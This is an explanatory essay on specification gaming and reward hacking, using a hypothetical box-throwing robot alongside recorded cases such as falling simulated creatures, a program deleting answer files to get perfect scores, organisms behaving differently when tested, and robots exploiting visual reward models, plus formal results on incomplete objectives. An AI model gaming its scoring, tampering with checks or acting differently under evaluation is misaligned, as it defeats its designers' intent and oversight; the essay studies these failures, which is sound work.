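# Specification gaming and unstated constraints: the robot that moves boxes by throwing them or falling over

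## The box-moving robot and the terms needed to discuss it

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets a goal as written but not as intended. AI researchers use the term mostly for systems that learn or search. A programmer supplies a score, the system looks for whatever raises it, and the highest-scoring solution turns out to be one that nobody would accept. This often happens because people leave out conditions so obvious to them that they never think to state them.

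In a hypothetical example, a robot's owner wants it to move ten boxes quickly from point A to point B. The robot could throw the boxes, breaking the fragile ones, or stack them all on itself and topple over so that they land at B. The boxes would arrive fast either way, but the owner would object to both methods.

The example has precedents in the research literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and that will therefore probably knock over a vase of water in its path. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, describes the same task of moving a box from A to B and adds scratched furniture and bumped people to the possible damage. Both papers discuss harm to the robot's surroundings, while the version here concerns damage to the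 box and the robot itself.

### Scoring five plans

Suppose four of the ten boxes are fragile, and the owner scores each attempt by the number of boxes at B minus 0.01 per second. The robot has five plans to choose from. The last column shows what happens to the score if the owner later subtracts 1 for each broken box.

| Plan | Time | Boxes broken | Robot at the end | Score | Score after the breakage charge |
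| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry all ten | 300 s | 0 | upright | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Throw all ten | 50 s | 4 | upright | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Topple over with all ten | 20 s | 4 | on the floor | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Carry the fragile four, throw six | 150 s | 0 | upright | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Carry the fragile four, topple with six | 140 s | 0 | on the floor | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Every plan gets all ten boxes to B, so the original score ranks the plans only by speed. Toppling with everything ranks first, and carrying everything, which is what the owner intended, ranks last. Any positive penalty for time would produce the same order as 0.01.

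After seeing the broken boxes, the owner adds the breakage penalty. Throwing every box and toppling with every box now both score below 6. The highest-scoring plan is to carry the four fragile boxes and topple with the other six, which scores 8.6. This plan keeps the contents intact but still leaves the robot on the floor. If the owner instead rules out any plan that leaves the robot on the floor but forgets about breakage, throwing every box scores highest, at 9.5, and four boxes break.

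The size of the penalty matters too. Before any penalty, toppling with everything scores 1.2 points more than the carry-and-topple plan, but it breaks four boxes. A penalty of less than 0.3 points per broken box would therefore leave it in first place. An owner who remembered to penalize breakage but set the penalty too low would end up with the same broken boxes as one who forgot.

With both repairs (a 1-point penalty per broken box and a requirement that the robot end upright), the best-scoring plan is to carry four boxes and throw six, which scores 8.5. This takes half as long as carrying everything and breaks nothing. The owner may never have thought of this plan and may well be pleased with it, provided the room is empty. If someone is standing between A and B, the plan is dangerous but still scores 8.5, because no term in the score refers to people.

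The same regress appears in Amodei and colleagues' vase example. A designer can penalise a robot for knocking over the vase, but the robot might disrupt many other things, such as an electrical socket or the walls, and it may not be feasible to list them all. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment," although that phrase can't be written directly into a reward function.

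### A falling tower and a throwing robot

The closest popular example to the box-moving robot comes from Janelle Shane, who writes about the odd things AI systems do. In her 2019 TED talk, *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think*, she described asking an AI to assemble robot parts into something that gets from Point A to Point B. Instead of building legs and walking, the AI tends to stack the parts into a tower, which falls over and lands at Point B. "Technically, this solves the problem," she said. The tower carries no cargo, so the only missing condition is that the robot should travel in a way it could repeat.

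Shane also helped to build such a tower by hand, at a workshop during the same conference. AI Weirdness' *Learning to hack like a faulty AI* (2019) describes how each team had four weak servo motors, craft materials and about an hour to make a robot that could reach a finish line one metre away across carpet. Her team made a tower that would fall onto the line. The host, Simone Giertz, began to object when she saw it half built, although she granted that the rules did not require every part of the robot to cross. She eventually let it compete, and it missed the line by an inch. No learning system took part, but the episode fairly illustrates how a missing condition tends to come to light. The person who set the task had not written the condition down, but she recognised the breach on sight.

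TossingBot is a real robot arm that learns to grasp objects and throw them into boxes outside its normal reach. *Unifying Physics and Deep Learning with TossingBot* (Zeng, 2019) reported that the arm threw with 85% accuracy after 10,000 attempts, or 14 hours, and picked objects twice as fast as earlier systems. By comparison, the box example is generous in making throwing six times as fast as carrying. TossingBot's designers wanted it to throw, so this was not specification gaming. They also stated that the system assumes objects can survive the landing, and Zeng left fragile ones to future work. Anyone using such an arm to sort glassware would have to add the requirement that objects survive the landing.

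### Terms

The *objective*, or *specification*, is what the designer gives the system to satisfy. It may be a reward function (a formula that turns events into a number), a fitness function (its equivalent in simulated evolution), a test that a program must pass, or an instruction in ordinary words. In the box example, it is the number of boxes at B minus 0.01 per second. The *intended outcome* is what the person who set the objective wanted, including conditions they did not state. An *unstated constraint* is a condition that is missing from the objective but that the person would insist on if asked. For example, the owner of the boxes would immediately say that the contents must not break.

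Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw a similar distinction for policymakers, using a robot that has to move a mug. Their "ideal specification" is everything the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug in a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes, perhaps a reward for keeping some distance from other objects, with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. They also describe a "revealed specification", which is what the system does once it is running. This behavior may be the first sign that the formula had a gap.

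The formula is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intended outcome. The number of boxes at B is a good proxy as long as the robot carries them, but not once it starts throwing them. The same problem can arise without a computer. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing trash to its handler. It began storing trash in a corner and tearing off small pieces, each of which earned it another fish.

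A *side effect* is a change to the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. Broken contents are a side effect under the owner's original score, but not once the owner adds a penalty for them. Amodei and colleagues distinguish negative side effects, where the objective leaves out part of the environment, from reward hacking, where the objective allows an easy solution that perverts the designer's intent. Toppling over with a full load seems to fit both descriptions, so the two categories are not strictly separate.

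An *optimiser* is any process that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective. One example is evolution inside a computer, where a program repeatedly keeps the best of many random variants and varies those again. Another is *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The training produces a *policy*, a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. A box robot learning this way would start with more or less random movements. At some point it would happen to fall towards B with a box in its arms and score higher than it had by walking slowly, and after that it would fall more often. The owner's wishes affect this process only through the score.

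A person given the same job would follow unstated constraints. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, that human players do this out of common sense, physical intuition or familiarity with the task, whereas an AI agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented."

The standard definition of *specification gaming*, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020), is behaviour which "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." They use "specification" broadly, to cover the reward, the training environment and any auxiliary rewards that designers give along the way to make learning easier. So a mistaken assumption, whether about a simulator's physics or about the room being empty, counts as a misspecification even if the reward formula is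 flawless. Dharna and colleagues similarly sort their cases into flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, and they admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

*Reward hacking* here means specification gaming by a system that learns from a reward signal or is scored by one. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that "reward hacking" sometimes refers only to exploits during training and sometimes to any exploitation of an evaluation function, even long after training. They focus on trained models, and they count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it.

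Taken literally, that wording awkwardly classes the plan of carrying four boxes and throwing six as gaming even in an empty room, because the plan has the top score under the repaired objective and the owner never intended any throwing. Elsewhere in the paper, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues write "undesired", which is probably closer to what they mean. The definition by Krakovna and colleagues avoids the problem because it depends on whether the person got the outcome they wanted, not on whether they foresaw the method.

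### Surprises that people welcome

The most famous welcome surprise is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program trained partly by reinforcement learning, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, a kind of move that players learn from an early age to make only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Google DeepMind puts the chance of the move being used at 1 in 10,000. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Silver says it is now part of what Go players know.

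Krakovna and colleagues put AlphaGo's move 37 at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, a robot arm that flipped over a Lego brick instead of stacking it. Both came from the same kind of search for anything that earns more reward, but the specifications differed. The rules of Go completely define winning, and AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so they have no reason to object to a strange legal move that wins. The arm's reward captured only part of what its designers meant by stacking.

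They also concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones. The box example suggests why. Carrying four boxes and throwing six is clever in an empty room but reckless when a person walks in, even though the robot, the plan and the score are the same. The score doesn't measure this difference, so a better search for high-scoring plans won't detect it.

A better search can make the outcome worse. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to the intended outcome. Under the owner's original, unrepaired score, a robot that searches only ways of carrying will settle at 7.0 points, and the owner will have no idea that anything is wrong with the score. If the search also covers throwing, the robot scores 9.5 and breaks four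 boxes. If it covers toppling as well, the robot scores 9.8, breaks four boxes and ends up on the floor. But a robot that can only carry will never discover the plan that does the job in half the time. Krakovna and colleagues add that for someone who is merely testing learning algorithms, gaming is a good sign, since it means the algorithm found a new way to reach the objective.

### Failures that are not specification gaming

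A robot with a weak grip also breaks boxes, but this is incompetence rather than specification gaming, because a box dropped halfway never reaches B and the robot loses points under the owner's score. Krakovna (2018) began a public list of specification gaming cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She called the category "somewhat vague" but reserved it for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions."

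Digit, a real box-moving prototype from Agility Robotics, fell a few times while working at a trade show in 2023. It belongs with the incompetent robots because falling interrupted its task, whereas the robot in the box example earns its points by falling. In *Do robots get tired of working, too?*, Swann (2023) checked social media posts claiming that Digit had chosen to stop working, and the company said the robot had made no such decision. Agility reported a 99% success rate over roughly 20 hours of live demonstrations, in a caption reproduced in Lead Stories' *Fact check robot did not commit suicide* (2023).

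Goal misgeneralisation is harder to tell apart from gaming, because the system looks skilful while doing the wrong thing. The designers' feedback is correct, but the system still learns the wrong goal from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth 0. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of those levels greatly reduced the failure.

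*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both this failure and plain incompetence. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. Getting stuck or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the competent failure scored worse here.

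This can happen with the box-moving robot too. If the owner trains it with the fully repaired score in an empty warehouse where every fragile box happens to be red, it may learn to carry red boxes and throw the rest. The owner would see nothing wrong during training, but the robot would then throw a fragile box that arrived in brown cardboard. The score would fall because it includes a penalty for breakage, whereas in specification gaming the score stays high while the owner is unhappy. The remedy differs too, since rewriting the score would not protect the brown box, but training with fragile boxes of many colours might.

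Writers agree on this distinction more than on the words for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" when the goal given to a system is an imperfect proxy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces specification gaming to a flawed specification and goal misgeneralisation to an "underspecified" one, meaning that several goals fit the training data equally well. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists under-specification as a frequent cause of goal misspecification. The owner's first score was certainly underspecified in the everyday sense, but breaking the boxes scored highest both in training and afterwards, so it counts as gaming under either scheme. A single robot can also have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes of AI systems in general. An owner might forget to rule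 out toppling, and the robot might also learn to be careful only with red boxes.

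## Recorded cases of robots and simulated creatures that met only the letter of a goal

Robots and simulated creatures have fallen over to reach a goal. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, and they grew tall and fell over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the episode in a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who simulate evolution.

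### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

Sims's creatures had bodies made of connected blocks, and a small neural network controlled the force at each joint. The body and the network evolved together. A typical population held 300 creatures. The program scored each one in a physics simulation, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with altered or recombined copies of the survivors. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

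For walking, the score was average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like wriggling, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to carry the motion further. A rigid tower of height *h* that tips over about its base moves its centre of mass roughly *h*/2 sideways, which averages *h*/20 per second over ten seconds. Doubling the height therefore doubles the score, and falling needs no coordination, whereas a walking creature has to move several joints in a useful rhythm to travel.

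The goal left out the condition that a creature should move by its own effort, in a way that it could keep up. Sims fixed this by delaying the start of scoring. The program first switched off friction and the creature's muscles and let the body settle until its centre of mass stopped sinking, so any tower had fallen before scoring began. The fix worked, and later runs produced creatures that shuffled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms. One kind wagged a limb in the air to rock itself forward, which Sims accepted because he used "walking" loosely for any movement over land.

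Swimming needed a different repair. Sims turned gravity off and added drag, so a creature could not gain speed by falling, but it could give one hard push at the start and then drift. He therefore gave speed in the final phase of the test more weight. In simplified form, with *v* for the speed in each second and *w* for the weight of that second:

score = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*v*₁₀) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₁₀)

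Suppose that in a ten-second test one creature kicks once, covers 5 metres in each of the first two seconds and then stops, while another paddles at a steady 0.8 metres per second. If every second counts equally, the kicker scores higher, with an average speed of 1.0 metres per second. If each of the last two seconds counts five times as much as an earlier one, the kicker's score falls to 0.56 and the paddler's stays at 0.8. This weighting rewards sustained movement without explicitly requiring it.

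On land, this weighting alone might have favoured a tower that stood still for eight seconds and then fell. The owner of the box robot could have the same problem if she wants the robot to stay fit for work and so tests it on two batches of ten boxes instead of one. Leaving aside throwing and the walk back, a robot that topples with the first batch never delivers the second. Carrying all twenty boxes takes 600 seconds and scores 14.0, but carrying the first ten and toppling with the last ten takes 320 seconds and scores 16.8, so the longer test only postpones the fall. Sims's settling period was the more reliable fix for walking because it removed the height that made falling score well.

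Falling can also be a successful strategy under other kinds of optimiser. In a 2018 experiment by Ha, a reinforcement learning agent that could modify its own body developed extremely long legs and reached the goal by falling forward.

### Jumping without leaving the ground

Krcah built on Sims's work in a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally, though, it produced a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was high from the start and the objective did not require it to leave the ground.

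To fix this, Krcah scored how far from the ground the block that started lowest got, so a motionless tower now earned nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than the earlier jumpers. When Krcah watched them move, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. This swung the foot, which held the scored block, high into the air, but the creature had not really jumped.

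Sims had used a similar-sounding measure for jumping, the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. The lowest part can change from moment to moment, so Krcah's somersaulting pole would have scored low, because its head is near the floor when its foot is in the air.

Sims's better measure captured what he wanted, but it relied on accurate physics, and his creatures exploited errors in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that his jumpers found a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. The simulator also calculated motion in steps by a simple method that became inaccurate when things moved fast. By quickly twitching small body parts, his swimmers built up errors that pushed them along at unrealistic speeds. Sims had to correct the simulator before he got creatures that obeyed the laws of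 physics.

### Solutions that an expert would have laughed at

Sims's and Krcah's scores left out conditions about movement. Other cases in the collection lacked a requirement that the answer be possible or useful.

Gagné and colleagues used simulated evolution to design a system of lenses to meet a set of formal optical specifications. The evolved design outperformed two earlier families of solutions by a factor of two, although another study had identified those families as probably optimal. However, one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specifications did not require that the system be possible to build. Lehman and colleagues do not mention a fix.

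The program GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scoring them by the number of tests the altered software passes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the sorting program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a condition people take for granted when sorting. In another experiment, one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all its rivals received perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues say that better tests or bans on certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired software in all the GenProg cases they describe.

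Four more of their anecdotes show how differently repairs can turn out.

| Objective | What evolved | Missing condition | Repair | Did it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrange carbon atoms so that their energy is low | All the atoms sat at a single point | Atoms cannot share a point | Physicists corrected the energy model | No. The next results broke another physical law, and the physicists left the project |
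| In a separate test, remove any mutant that copies itself faster than its parent | Organisms stopped copying themselves when they met the test's inputs | Act the same in the test as outside it | The researcher, Ofria, gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment | No. Organisms sped up only some of the time and slipped through. Tracking each lineage's copying rate then worked |
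| Eat food and avoid poison | Networks ignored the items and alternated between eating and refusing | Judge each item by what it is | Researchers shuffled the items, which had always alternated | Yes |
| Train video-game robots to get past walls | Robots wiggled their way up the walls | Walk around the wall | The developers closed a loophole in the game engine | Yes |

The two repairs that worked immediately each blocked the only easy way to meet the letter of the goal without doing what was intended. The other two repairs left another easy way open, and I doubt anyone could have predicted which repairs would work by reading them.

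Lehman and colleagues attribute the missing conditions to experts, who consider some solutions so ridiculous or undesirable that they never think to exclude or penalise them. In their example, Schoenauer and others used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The objective was a standard geological measure of how well the waves align, which did not include an expert's knowledge of what rock layouts are plausible. Evolution produced layouts with very high scores, but an expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which he said could not count as a solution for "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

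This explanation fits the lens and the empty list well, but it fits Krcah's second failure less well. By then he had seen one cheat and was writing the new measure to exclude it, and his formula still didn't rule out enough.

### Robots that had to move an object

The Lego-flipping arm comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for finished stacks, because random movements rarely produce one. The researchers added smaller rewards for earlier steps, 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for a finished stack. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding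 the brick".

That was true only if the program measured the height from the right point on the brick. One version used the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face, and the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick so that this face ended up on top. The reward did not require the arm to lift the brick. The final system no longer used the flip, and it stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

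Popov and colleagues found two other failures while designing the reward. In one, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward. To avoid such problems, they also tried starting practice runs at points along a successful attempt by an already trained controller. A reward for finished stacks alone was then enough, and flipping the brick earned nothing. This method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

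Krakovna and colleagues later sketched a fuller specification to illustrate how easily a designer can miss a criterion. The bottom face of the red brick must be high, its top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. A flipped brick fails the second condition. But all three conditions describe only the two bricks, so an arm that stacked the bricks correctly and swept everything else off the table would still satisfy them.

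FetchPush, a simulated task in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is closer to the box example. A robot arm has to move a box to a target location on a table, and the designers locked the arm's fingers so that it could not grasp the box. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the goal consists of three coordinates for the box's final position. In 2018 Chopra reported that an arm trained on FetchPush had reached the goal by moving the table. This worked because the coordinates mark a point in space, which the box can reach by moving with the table. Caldwell, Kwak and Rivera use the case as an example of reward hacking in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a set of Stanford teaching slides.

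The designers had thought of the fingers but not the table. Caldwell and colleagues don't mention a fix. Fastening the simulated table to the floor would presumably be enough, but a real arm strong enough to drag furniture would need a penalty for dragging it.

In a 2017 experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk with a ball on its back without dropping it. The robot let the ball fall into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor with the ball stuck there. This met the goal as scored, because the ball never hit the ground.

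The best-known case of throwing is a simulated pancake robot. Its developer gave the robot arm a small reward for every frame of the simulation and ended the session when the pancake hit the floor. The arm flung the pancake as far as it could, which kept it in the air longer and earned more reward. Nothing in the reward required the pancake to stay in the pan. The developer then rewarded the arm for keeping the pancake near the centre of the pan, and it did so until the end of the session.

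But keeping the pancake in the pan would also have earned more under the first reward. The developer noticed this and concluded that the training had got stuck on an inferior solution. The pancake robot therefore differs from the toppling box robot, whose plan does have the highest score. The first reward was carelessly designed, since it left out the pan, but a better search might have found the intended behaviour without any change to the reward. Krakovna and colleagues' warning that better algorithms find worse loopholes would not have applied here.

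The same developer built a second robot to carry butter across a counter to a plate. It received a reward for being close to the plate and a larger one for arriving, which ended the session. At first the reward for closeness was too high, so the robot stopped just short of the plate and kept collecting points. Rebalancing the rewards fixed this. The arm that would not let go of its brick had the same fault in its reward design, since it also earned rewards for progress that would stop once it finished the task.

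OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The objective was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route rather than by advancing around the course. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The objective left out the condition that the boat should finish the race. OpenAI suggested human demonstrations, human feedback and training on many similar games as remedies, but did not report trying any of them on the boat.

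*Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments* (2026) describes a robot that, like TossingBot, is supposed to throw. It has to get an object into a basket beyond its arm's reach, and the researchers made avoiding collisions with obstacles part of the task from the beginning.

### Robots that learn from a camera's view

In all these cases, a person wrote the scoring rule by hand. Robot researchers increasingly use a visual reward model instead, a neural network that uses camera images and an instruction to estimate how well the robot is doing. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an easily overlooked failure in such models, which might be expected to supply some of the common sense that a formula lacks.

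Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They rewarded the arm according to the probability of success estimated by Robometer, a reward model for robots. After training, the rate at which the arm opened the middle drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers based the reward on the simulator's own record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed, so the extra failures came from the reward model.

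The instruction specified the middle drawer, but the reward model's score barely reflected that condition. Robometer ranks a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when the failure involves the wrong drawer. Most failed attempts achieve little and score low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace, so the arm fumbled less and opened the right drawer more often, but also the wrong one. A developer who checked only the reward model's overall accuracy and the rising success rate would not have noticed the problem.

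Luo and colleagues then applied this explanation to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube while another lay nearby. Before training, they used it to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. I find this much more convincing than an explanation fitted to a result afterwards.

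They fixed this by rescoring every attempt on redrawn images, in which all objects that the instruction did not name were back in their original places. Opening the upper drawer then earned no credit. They trained the policies in simulation and tested them on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Policy on the real arm | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
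| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer's score for redrawn images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The repair worked both in simulation and on the real arm, but it did not forbid the robot to touch the upper drawer. In simulation, the share of all attempts, including successful ones, that opened that drawer further still rose by about 5 percentage points, roughly as much as with the simulator's own record. Someone who wanted the upper drawer left alone would have to add that requirement.

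General-purpose models seem to be worse than specialised ones at judging whether a robot has succeeded. *SOLE-R1* (2026) studies robots whose only reward comes from a model watching them, and compares a specialised model, also called SOLE-R1, with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It reports that training with the general-purpose models failed mainly through reward hacking, with the models rating attempts as successful when the robot had achieved little. The specialised model's failures more often came from rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. All the models sometimes gave moderate scores to unfinished tasks that looked right, for instance when objects were close together or lined up. Human judges have made a similar mistake about a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

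### How often it happens

Collections of cases don't show how common specification gaming is. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. The public list that Krakovna introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* merges earlier lists with cases that readers send in, and had about 60 entries by 2020. People send in striking cases, such as a boat that goes round in circles on fire, but not the many runs in which a sloppy objective happened to produce good behaviour. They probably also leave out minor cases, such as a creature that gained a few per cent by leaning forward.

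The lists miss many real cases as well. Lehman and colleagues say that most surprising results in digital evolution have never been published, because researchers regard them as a nuisance, fix the bug and run the experiment again. They think the most common kind of surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. That may well be right, but it doesn't establish how often such gaps occur across all experiments.

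The recorded cases show that the behaviour occurs under both evolution and reinforcement learning, and they often include a mechanism that one can check. Measuring how often it occurs requires experiments that count every attempt. Luo and colleagues did this, and found that wrong-drawer failures rose in all five of their main training runs with Robometer. But they had placed a partly open drawer right above the one they asked for, so their figures don't measure how often a robot would go wrong in an ordinary kitchen.

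## Mathematical results on what an objective leaves out

Mathematical models can show when an incomplete objective must do harm, though recorded cases can't show how often it does. Most of these models rest on the idea that an optimiser will take time, effort or money away from whatever the objective omits if it can use them to raise the score.

In the box example, careful handling takes time, and the owner's original score deducts points for time but not for breakage. The robot saves 250 seconds and gains 2.5 points by throwing all ten boxes instead of carrying them. If careful handling took no extra time, the robot would gain nothing by handling the boxes carelessly and would break them only by accident.

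### Dividing effort between speed and care

Suppose a robot has ten units of effort to divide between speed, *x*, and care, *y*. The true value to the owner is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, but the objective includes only speed, so the proxy is ln *x*. The true value falls without limit as care approaches zero. The last column shows the true value if square roots replace the logarithms.

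| Speed | Care | Proxy (ln *x*) | True value (ln *x* + ln *y*) | True value with square roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | −6.91 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.30 | below any number | 3.16 |

If the robot starts with one unit of speed and shifts effort from care to speed, the true value at first rises with the proxy. It peaks when effort is split evenly between the two, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Near the end, cutting care from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the proxy by only about 0.001 and lowers the true value by 4.6.

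Researchers call this pattern Goodhart's law and trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this case, the measure stays good until the split is even.

Giving care too little weight does much less damage than leaving it out. If the owner gives care a tenth of its proper weight, the proxy is ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y*, and the robot settles at about 9.1 units of speed and 0.9 of care, which has a value of 2.11 to the owner. Each further cut in care lowers the proxy by more than the last, so even a small weight eventually stops the robot from cutting further. The penalty for broken boxes did not have this effect, because it was the same for every box, and setting it too low left the robot's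 choice unchanged.

### When any omission is costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalises the example. The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and the person's utility *U* rises with each of them. The attributes all draw on a limited resource, so they can't all rise together, and each has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, bringing the proxy as close as it can to its highest possible value, or raising it forever if there is no highest value.

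If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it further, spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher. This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable.

The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is disastrous. The first condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. Then, for any *u*, however low, optimising any continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes eventually brings the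 true utility down to *u* or below.

The proof uses the same exchange of resources:

1. Among the possible states worth at least *u*, pick the one with the highest proxy value. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
2. Lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resource on a mentioned one. The proxy rises, because the omitted attribute doesn't enter into it.
3. The first state already had the highest proxy value of any state worth at least *u*. The new state must therefore be worth less than *u*, and so must every other state that scores as high.
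4. A robot that keeps optimising eventually reaches such scores.

Compactness is also necessary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, without it, an incomplete proxy can be fully optimised in a way that keeps returning the person's utility to at least some fixed level.

The loss is limited when value has a floor, as it does with the square roots in the table. Putting all the effort into speed is then worth 3.16, against 4.47 for an even split, so the owner loses at most 29% of the value if the robot ignores care. She may even gain, because a robot that starts with only one unit of effort on speed and one on care is worth 2.00, and this rises to 3.16 when it abandons care for speed. With logarithms, the same robot's value starts at 0 and falls without limit. Square roots are probably the better model when the robot might break crockery, and logarithms when it might injure a person standing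 between A and B.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Whichever two of these attributes the proxy includes, optimising it eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

### Remedies that provably work

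One remedy is to make the robot hold constant every attribute its objective leaves out. Suppose it starts with one unit each of speed and care and must keep care at one. It can raise speed to 9, which raises the true value from 0 to 2.20. Every gain in the proxy is now an equal gain in true value, although the result is below the 3.22 that an even split between speed and care would give. The remedy is difficult to apply because the robot has to hold constant many attributes that nobody has written down.

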